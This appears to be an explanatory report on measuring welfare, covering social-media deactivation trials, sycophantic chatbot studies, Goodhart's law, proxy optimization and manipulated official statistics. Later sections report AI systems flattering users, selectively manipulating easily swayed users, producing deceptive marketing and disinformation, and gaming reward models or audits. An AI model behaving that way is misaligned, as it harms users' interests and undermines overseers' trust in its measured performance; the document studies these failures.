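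In January 2018, Facebook publicly moved away from time spent as a measure of success. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He cited research suggesting that passive use was worse for wellbeing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company then reported that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

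The new target also had problems. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, Facebook had also been worried that users were commenting and posting less. It gave one point for a like and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Posts that made people angry attracted many comments, and the company's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage to get more comments. Facebook replied that it had teams working to limit harmful content and that political division had many other causes. In 2020 it stopped giving weight to the "angry" reaction. The *Washington Post* later reported, again from internal documents, that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

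Facebook's experience suggests that replacing hours with a richer measure of interaction does not help much if the new measure still rises when people are upset. The company also continued to track time spent. In July 2025 its parent, Meta, told investors that better AI recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent. It said it cared more about whether people finished what they came to do, and also looked at whether they came back. Returning users are better evidence of value than long sessions, since a good assistant should often save time. But people may also come back because they have grown dependent on it.

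## When people's choices and their reports disagree

Economists who measure a person's willingness to accept (WTA) payment for giving up a service treat her choices as evidence of what is good for her. Researchers who ask how satisfied or anxious she feels rely on her reports instead. The two usually agree, since people mostly choose things they expect to enjoy. But in several experiments, people who wanted money to give up social media, and whom researchers paid to do so, felt slightly better, on average, once they had left. Their reports suggest that the service was not good for them, even though their choices suggest that it was.

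### Paid to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. About 61% (1,661 people) would do it for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random selection of them $102 to deactivate. The rest of this group kept using Facebook as a control.

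Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People also used other social media less and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarized. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the control group.

By a rough calculation, a WTA survey would value the month without Facebook as a loss of $100 to the median user, while a WELLBY appraisal would value it as a gain of £180. This assumes that a standard deviation of life satisfaction is two points on the 0 to 10 scale, and that life satisfaction rose as much as the wellbeing index did, in standard deviations. Four weeks at 0.18 extra points then come to 0.014 WELLBYs, or £180 at the British Treasury's rate of £13,000 per WELLBY.

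After the experiment, the people who had left used Facebook much less than the control group. They also asked for up to 14% less money to leave for another four weeks. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate consumer surplus. Another abstract of the study, listed under Allcott and Braghieri, describes any such bias as probably minor compared with the large surplus that Facebook generates. Both statements fit the data, because even after a 14% drop, a person who had wanted $100 would still want $86.

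Several of the same researchers ran a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week. They offered 27% $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for one. Because the control group also took a break, everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. This made the six-week group less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

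At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. An index of the three answers was 0.060 standard deviations better for those who had left Facebook for six weeks, and 0.041 better for those who had left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small compared with those of psychological treatments, which improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite.

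Phone data showed that people moved most of their Facebook time, and all of their Instagram time, to other apps, so the trial mainly compared each platform with other uses of a phone. The trial also left out everyone who would have refused $25 a week. Those people's choices and reports might differ more than anyone else's, or they might not differ at all.

### When people would pay for everyone to leave

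People might demand money to leave a platform that makes them unhappy partly because their friends are still on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at American colleges. They asked each student for the smallest payment they would accept to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then described a larger study, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at the university joined, and asked what payment each student would want if all the other participants had been asked to leave too. Finally, the students chose between everyone staying and everyone leaving, including themselves, with different sums of money attached to each option.

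| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would want $55 | would want $47 |
| Leaving when others have the same offer | would want $39 | would want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a student's welfare would be 0 if TikTok did not exist. Using it while everyone else does gives her −$24, because she would pay that much to be rid of it. Missing out while everyone else uses it gives her −$79. If she leaves alone she drops from −$24 to −$79, so she demands $55. In general,

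WTA for leaving alone = value of the product's existence − value of missing out

where both values are relative to a world without the product. WTA is positive whenever missing out is worse than taking part, even if taking part is worse than having no product at all. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

The same calculation for Instagram puts the cost of missing out at $53. Students who did not use the platforms gave answers of a similar size. They would pay an average of $65 for everyone to leave TikTok and $39 for everyone to leave Instagram, though only 25 students were in the Instagram group. On a campus with 80 TikTok users and 20 non-users, a standard WTA survey would record a benefit of $4,400 over four weeks, but TikTok would cost the 100 students $3,220 by their own valuations.

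To check whether students simply disliked technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, which don't leave non-users out. Students still put a large positive value on everyone having maps.

A company can profit from a trap by making non-users stand out. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. This may increase demand for iPhones without making them better. Persuading people to leave together may not end the trap. TikTok users would still want $39 to stay away even if most of their fellow students were leaving, so many might return.

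The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students anywhere. Students in the Instagram experiment had, on average, given it a 45% chance. About half of the users the researchers approached declined to take part, some saying they did not want to miss out. The median Instagram user put a small positive value, $10, on the platform's existence. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who would pay for a shared four-week break.

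The experiment is strong evidence against adding up individual WTA for social platforms. It doesn't show that people choose badly, because each student may be right to stay on a platform while the others do. Many of them want everyone to leave together, which the usual WTA question doesn't include as an option.

### Flattering chatbots and time away from AI

People can use a chatbot alone, so they have less reason to fear missing out if they don't use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether chatbots affect how people see their friends and family. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Over three weeks, the people with chatbots had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as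 whether to end a friendship. The researchers picked dilemmas in which uncritical agreement could do harm.

By the end of the trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale. Ruan and colleagues describe them as more likely to return to the chatbot, but the trial measured how inclined people felt to ask it for advice, not whether they went back.

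In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in mood, intellectual humility or how well people felt other humans understood them. The fall in social satisfaction was an exploratory result measured against a neutral chatbot, so it does not show that people would have been better off with no chatbot.

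In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to do so for two weeks or for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company.

Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of AI. Their working hours did not change significantly. But in open-ended answers, 42% described little or no change in their social lives, about as many as described an improvement.

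The two-week break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing, but Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed smaller ones. Two weeks after it ended, they estimated improvements of 0.08 in emotional state and 0.07 in wellbeing. These are slightly larger than the effect of leaving Facebook, but with only 442 people answering, they could easily be due to chance. Drop-out may also have biased the results. About 26% of the control group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI, who stood to earn far more. The researchers adjusted for this, but the people who left may still have differed in ways nobody measured.

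Other trials had mixed results. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group that abstained, as Ruan and colleagues point out. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues, because talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and still replace conversations with people over several weeks.

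In the 2025 experiment with relationship-seeking AI, more people intended to seek AI companionship, but Zhao and colleagues cite it among the trials that found little change in wellbeing. A measure based on choices could therefore rise while reported wellbeing barely changed.

### How each side explains the conflict

Economists who trust reports more argue that people misjudge how they will feel without a service, or open it out of habit. The lower valuations after four weeks without Facebook support this view. But people who had felt better without Facebook still wanted most of the original sum to leave again, when they should have asked for little or nothing if mistakes were the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the improvement, since 0.09 standard deviations is a small change for one person to detect amid a month's ordinary ups and downs. The evidence for AI is weaker. After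 giving it up for two weeks, people said they were using it less than the control group did, but logs from those who shared them showed no significant difference.

Those who trust choices over reports reply that people care about more than how they feel. People who left Facebook, for example, knew less about the news, and someone might accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tested this idea in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). One question described two jobs, one paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and the other paying $140,000 with six. People said which job they would choose and which would make them happier. Across all the questions, the two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, concerns such as money, a sense of purpose, control over life and family happiness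 helped explain the choice.

Those choices were hypothetical, but Benjamin and colleagues later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The trade-offs in their real rankings differed substantially from those in their predictions of their own wellbeing. These studies show that people knowingly choose things they do not expect to make them happiest, but not that their predictions are accurate, or that something is better for a person because they want it more than happiness.

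The trials were short, which gives both sides a reason for caution. A Facebook user who leaves for a month might feel relief at first and lose touch with distant friends only after a year. Or the benefits of leaving might build up slowly. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, but only in the survey two weeks after the trial ended. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off over months or years.

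Each explanation probably accounts for part of the conflict, and how much may depend on the product. The collective trap fits TikTok much better than it fits a private chatbot. Gaps between wellbeing and other goals could arise with either. (Problems with answer scales could also distort the size of these effects, but a randomized control group protects against most of them unless leaving the service changes how people use the scale.)

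### Preferences that the product has shaped

All these explanations assume that a person has settled preferences, even if she acts on them badly. A product can also change what she wants. Suppose a man values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with a chatbot at 6. After a year of flattering conversations, he values the friends at 5 and the chatbot at 7, so he stays in. Each evening he spends with the chatbot instead of his friends leaves him 4 worse off by his old standards and 2 better off by his new ones. He may understand himself perfectly both before and after the change, so better information would not settle which standard to use.

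A survey does not avoid the problem, because people rate their evenings by their current standards. The trial of sycophantic chatbots may show an early change in those standards. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than it did, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot the difference was 0.13, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from AI raises the standard by which people judge their relationships, so the users' friends may have been as good company as before.

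Perrier treats this as a kind of externality, an effect on someone that market prices leave out. A "manipulation externality" occurs when one agent's actions change how another person forms preferences, and so which affordable options that person would choose, and no one has priced, regulated or compensated for the effect. Unlike pollution, manipulation changes the standard by which the person's harm is judged. Perrier does not count changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information.

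Without that exception, a good music teacher would count as a manipulator. But the exception is hard to apply. A chatbot that patiently introduces someone to jazz and one that gradually makes someone's friends seem dull may both be following the same instruction to be engaging, and both users may describe the change as something they learned about themselves.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from inconsistent choices. They count option A as better for someone than option B if she never chooses B when A is available, no matter how or when the choice comes up. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, the method does not rank them.

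For example, suppose someone gives the two median answers from Sunstein's pilot survey. She would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but demand $59 to stop. Facebook is therefore worth more to her than 50 cents and less than $60. Between $1 and $59, her choice depends on how the question is asked, so Bernheim and Rangel would report that range instead of a single figure.

Analysts can narrow such a range by discarding choices based on a misunderstanding. If evidence showed that she demanded $59 because she misread the offer, they could ignore that answer, but thinking Facebook was bad for her would not be reason enough. Deciding what counts as a misunderstanding still takes judgement. One analyst might discard every choice by people who had not yet tried life without Facebook, and another might discard none.

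The method handles the collective trap easily. Leaving alone and leaving together are different options, so a student can consistently refuse the first and accept the second. The method is less helpful for the man with the chatbot. He chose his friends last year and the chatbot this year, so it cannot rank the two. That seems to reflect the evidence fairly, but it gives a ministry little to act on. If he had grown up with the chatbot, he would have no earlier choices that conflicted with his present ones, and the method would rank the chatbot above his friends.

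### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by randomizing whole communities as well as individuals. They would pay nearly everyone at some universities to leave a platform, a scattered few at others, and nobody at the rest. Some breaks would last a month and others a year. Beforehand, participants would state their WTA for leaving alone and for leaving together, and predict how they would feel. During the break, they would report their mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and sense of purpose, and take tests of things they might value for other reasons, such as knowledge of the news. Afterwards, the researchers would show them how they and others had fared, and offer them real money to leave again.

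| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and habit | People feel better even when they leave alone, and ask for much less once they have seen the results |
| Effects on other people | People feel much better when everyone leaves than when they leave alone |
| Short trials | The effects after a year differ in size or direction from those after a month |
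| Reports that miss what people value | People who know they felt better without the platform still want to return, and can point to something they lost |

Testing whether a product has shaped its users' preferences would require people who had never used it. Researchers could give half of them access now and the other half a year later, then show both groups the same evidence about how users' lives had changed and ask whether they would want that change. If the groups still disagreed, experience with the product would have changed their standards, and more data on their moods would not show which group to believe. This test is becoming harder to run for AI assistants because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the number of people who don't use AI is shrinking.

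The trial would also need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, and more if researchers randomized whole universities. TikTok users wanted an average of $39 for four weeks when others had the same offer. At that rate, paying 4,400 of them would cost about $170,000 for four weeks or $2.2 million for a year. Recruitment would probably be the greater obstacle, since Bursztyn and colleagues could not sign up two-thirds of the students at a single university. A government that already planned to restrict a platform could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which areas start first.

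## What optimization does to an imperfect measure

Even if researchers settled the conflict between choices and reports and agreed on a measure that tracked welfare closely in every country they studied, the measure could fail once a government or an AI system began trying to raise it. GDP, for example, tracks the welfare index of Jones and Klenow closely, but we can infer little from that about a country whose government would do anything to raise GDP.

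Goodhart first stated his law in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it.

### Four ways for a target to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. In one, regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also tends to select for errors that inflated it. Suppose a government pilots hundreds of programmes. Their true effects on life satisfaction average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and survey error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If both follow a normal curve, on average only 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%, of an apparent gain is real. A programme that seems to add 0.6 points probably adds about 0.12. The programme with the highest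 score still has the highest expected effect, and statisticians can correct for the exaggeration if they know how large the errors usually are.

In extremal Goodhart, the optimizer pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. If a ministry saw busy parents benefit from extra free time and then maximized free time for everyone, it would go far past the point where wellbeing levels off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it can set in suddenly.

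Causal Goodhart happens when an optimizer acts on something that accompanies welfare but doesn't produce it. Sociable people, for example, eat with friends more often and also tend to be happier. If a ministry made office workers eat lunch together, they would spend more time on shared meals but have no more friends than before. Falsifying the figures is the simplest version, because it changes only the measure.

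Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Suppose a government paid AI companies a bonus for every user whose life satisfaction rose over a year. A company could sign up people who had just divorced, since most of them would have recovered anyway. It could also make new users miserable for the first week, creating the problem it was paid to solve, much as the cobra breeders did.

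The online critique *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional error is not what Goodhart meant. The second objection is fair, because regressional error alone makes a target disappointing but not harmful. A government that abandoned its measure after every disappointing result would give up real gains.

### Leaving out part of what people value

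A target can do harm even if everything in it is accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources to provide several things people value, and an optimizer whose target counts only some of those things. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, everything the target omits will be at its lowest possible level. If anything omitted were above that level, the optimizer could score higher by reducing it and spending the freed resources on something the target counts.

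Their second theorem gives two conditions under which this is disastrous. First, for any level of welfare one names, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one thing the target omits must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, full optimization drives welfare below the named level, regardless of which things the target counts.

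An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the second condition matters. In the example, people value two things, consumption and friendship, and welfare is their sum. Limited resources keep 2^consumption + 2^friendship from exceeding 20. A government starts with a lot of friendship and tells an optimizer to maximize consumption.

| | Consumption | Friendship | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
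| Starting point | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Best possible balance | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Maximum consumption, if friendship cannot fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Maximum consumption, if friendship can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

At first the target works well, because people gain more from consumption than they lose in friendship. An evaluator who checked at that stage would conclude that consumption was a good proxy. In the last row, the optimizer gives up ten units of friendship for an extra 0.07 units of consumption, because friendship has no weight in the target.

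If the government had started with 2 units of each, welfare would have been 4, and maximizing consumption would have raised it to 4.25 as long as friendship could not fall below 0. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete target makes people worse off. Neth also objects that the theorem's first condition fails if there is any limit to how bad life can get, although an incomplete target could do harm even then.

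He proposes a simpler condition, which is that the target omits something so important that any world with the least possible amount of it would be worse than today's. If that holds, full optimization leaves people worse off than doing nothing. GDP probably meets this condition, since it omits friendship and unpaid care, and few people would accept a life without either in exchange for a higher income. But these results concern the end of the process and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

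### Why rare, large errors matter most

A measure that includes everything can still contain errors. Suppose each policy's score is its true value plus an error, and an optimizer keeps only the policies with the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the result depends on the tails of the distributions of true values and errors, meaning how common extreme values are in each. Height has a light tail, because nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people have thousands of times the average.

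Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, summarize what happens when the error is unrelated to the true value:

| True value | Error | Result of selecting ever more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Light tail | Light tail | Benign: true value keeps rising, although the scores become less informative about which of the top policies is best |
| Light tail | Heavy tail | Weak: true value stops short of its maximum, and may end up no better than average |
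| Heavy tail | Light tail | No failure |
| Heavy tail | Heavy tail | Depends on which tail is heavier |

They use "strong" only for cases where true value falls to its minimum. In their example, this happens because the largest errors occur where true value is lowest. National statistics might have errors like this if the governments with the most to hide also published the least reliable figures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers.

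A heavy tail in measurement error can make an otherwise useful search useless, as a small calculation shows. In the first version, an AI system compares policies whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A survey measures each policy with a normally distributed error that has the same standard deviation, and the system picks the policy with the highest score. In the second version, one policy in 1,000 also happens to distort the survey in a way that raises its score by between 100 and 10,000 points.

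| Policies compared | Average true effect of the winner, ordinary error only | Average true effect if one policy in 1,000 fools the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ordinary error, comparing more policies always helps. In the second version, it helps only until the search includes a policy that scores well on the survey without improving welfare. A ministry whose staff could compare only 100 policies might use the survey successfully for years, then gain nothing from it after handing the task to an AI system that could compare 10,000.

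El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, the strictest selection it supports is the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. By the same formula, the limit for GDP, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the Jones and Klenow index, would be the top 20%. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how heavy the tail of GDP's errors is.

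### Official figures under pressure

Governments that depend on good economic news have a reason to exaggerate it. Luis Martinez compared reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with night-time light, which satellites record and governments can hardly falsify. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarizes his main estimate as an overstatement of about 35%, so an autocracy would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. Over the 21 years of his study, it would report total growth of 75% when its economy had grown by 52%.

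Light might also rise more slowly with output in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation, such as a different mix of industries. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, finds that the gap remains after he accounts for many differences between countries, and that it is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints. In a Harris School of Public Policy interview, *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that autocracies don't seem to inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade. The excess is in public investment and government consumption. Differences in lighting would not easily explain that pattern, so manipulation is the more convincing explanation, even if the 35% is rough.

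Official numbers face more checks in democracies, though democracies are not more honest by nature. Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists, opposition legislators and freedom of information requests all put the numbers under scrutiny, and that autocracies largely lack these checks.

International organizations can give way to pressure too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. According to Clinical Trials Arena, leaders including Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin based national targets on the ranking, and the Bank made some of its loans conditional on improvement.

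Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the World Bank, reported improper data changes in their *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The changes affected China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition but appeared in 78th place. According to the blog post *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first tried including Hong Kong's data, and someone then modified China's indicators for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The investigators said that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, had become directly involved. She rejected their findings about her role. By then she led the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post.

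Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the Bank had paused the ranking in 2020 and scrapped it the following year. The Bank's staff did not work for any of the governments they ranked, but this formal independence was not enough, because at the time of the 2018 edition the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was one of its largest members.

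### AI systems trained on a proxy

Developers of AI systems can measure over-optimization more precisely than economists, because they can repeat an experiment and vary how hard the system optimizes. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against the smaller models while tracking the large model's scores for those answers.

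The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept going up. In one method, the chatbot wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. The gain in true score then followed a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers depart from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Gao and colleagues note that regressional error of the ordinary kind could not explain the fall, since it would only slow the rise. Their models are old by now and their "true" score came from another AI system, but the experiment shows clearly that a useful proxy can become harmful through optimization alone.

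In the AI Economist, a 2020 project at the software company Salesforce, Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated workers who gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a second AI system set their income taxes to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. The policy it learned scored 16% higher on this measure than one based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the simulated workers had learned to shift income between tax periods to lower their taxes. In a test with human players, the learned policy did about as well as the Saez formula.

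This result is moderately encouraging because the learned policy coped with people trying to game the tax. But the target left out the effort of working, which the simulated workers disliked, because productivity counted only what they earned. If a policy made everyone work twice as long for twice the income, equality would stay the same and the score would double, however much they disliked the extra hours.

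A target based on users' approval helped cause a failure in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update included several other changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

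OpenAI's checks had not caught the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users who tried it in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Both of these measures were similar to the one OpenAI was optimizing. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes chatbots trained to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would barely have changed. Adding safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

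In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 189% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, so the percentages would probably differ with real audiences, but the experience with GPT-4o suggests that training for approval has the same kind of effect there.

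### What an optimizer can reach

An optimizer can raise a welfare measure without improving lives by changing the record, by changing how people behave or answer, or by changing the standards by which they judge their lives. The measures differ in how exposed they are to each:

| Measure | The record | The respondent | The person's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Generous deflators, longer software licences | Paying for care that used to be unpaid | Advertising that creates new wants |
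| Value of a statistical life | Choice of studies | Leaving people little else to buy | A greater fear of death |
| Willingness to accept | Simulated respondents | Dependence, fewer alternatives | Tastes that the product has formed |
| Life satisfaction | Question order, missing respondents, AI answers | Coaching | Lower expectations |
| Capability indices | Rights that exist only on paper | Enrolment without learning | Little effect, unless people's wants decide what goes on the list |
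| Time use and the U-index | Chores relabelled as leisure | Steering people away from difficult activities | A preference for undemanding activities |

Auditors can do most to protect the record, because they can check it for false entries. Respondents are harder to protect, because a person who has lost the skill to write her own letters is answering honestly when she demands more money to give up her AI assistant. If an optimizer has changed people's standards, every entry may be accurate and every respondent sincere, so an audit would find nothing wrong.

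El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system that had this effect. Each user had a fixed underlying preference, but their stated preference drifted towards whatever they had recently seen. The designers' test underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the highest-scoring system delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best candidate did. They present this as a toy example, and it shows only that such a failure is possible.

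This makes it hard to choose a target. Life expectancy and child nutrition barely depend on anyone's state of mind, so an optimizer can't raise them by persuading people. But they omit most of what makes a life good, so a government that targets them runs the risk that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Life satisfaction omits much less, but an optimizer can raise it by influencing what people think, so targeting it exposes citizens to manipulation.

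### When strong optimization does no harm

Optimizing harder for an imperfect measure keeps helping if the measure's errors have light tails and are unrelated to true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for chatbots whose training includes a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. If the errors have heavy tails, the penalty doesn't help, because a chatbot can get an enormous average reward by producing an extremely high-scoring answer on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. But two fairly small models are little evidence about the systems of 2026, and they expect that real errors are not independent of true value.

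A target is also safer to optimize when the true benefits have a heavy tail. If a few health programmes save hundreds of times as many lives per pound as the typical one, and survey errors are modest, the programme with the highest measured effect is very likely among the best. An optimizer told to reduce child deaths in a poor country could probably optimize very hard and still find children who needed vaccines and clean water. In Neth's example, too, the government that started with little of either good gained from maximizing just one.

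Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, answer that nobody can tell in advance where optimization will turn harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on it. Their premise is persuasive, because in the table of policies above, a ministry that compared 100 policies would usually see no warning of what would happen at 10,000. They also suggest that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for powerful systems. Their argument is that the favourable conditions are unlikely, but nobody has measured the tails of the errors in any national welfare statistic.

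### Defences and what they cost

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) accepts that some distortion is unavoidable. Governments can still reduce it, starting with the choice of who collects the data. Martinez's findings suggest that figures are most reliable when someone outside the government holds a matching record, as trading partners do for exports. A statistical office could check other measures in a similar way, for example by comparing school enrolment with independent tests of what pupils know. These checks take time and money, and the outsiders also need protection from pressure, as the *Doing Business* case shows.

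Officials can also keep some measures out of the target and use them only to check it. Night-time light suits this purpose because no government gains from raising it. If lenders began to reward it, governments could leave street lamps on in empty districts. An audit measure also loses some of its value each time someone acts on it. A developer who discards every AI system that fails a secret test, and keeps training until one passes, is also optimizing for the secret test, only more slowly. OpenAI's expert testers gave it a check separate from user ratings, but acting on that check would have meant delaying a product that did well on the other measures.

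Random checks make it cheaper to verify many claims. Suppose a district gains £1 million by inflating its results, and inspectors thoroughly examine one district in 20. Inflating the results pays unless the penalty is above £20 million, which few districts could afford. Inspecting one in four would lower that threshold to £4 million but cost five times as much. Checks also fail if an optimizer can predict which cases the inspectors will examine, or if it behaves badly only towards a small group, like the 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

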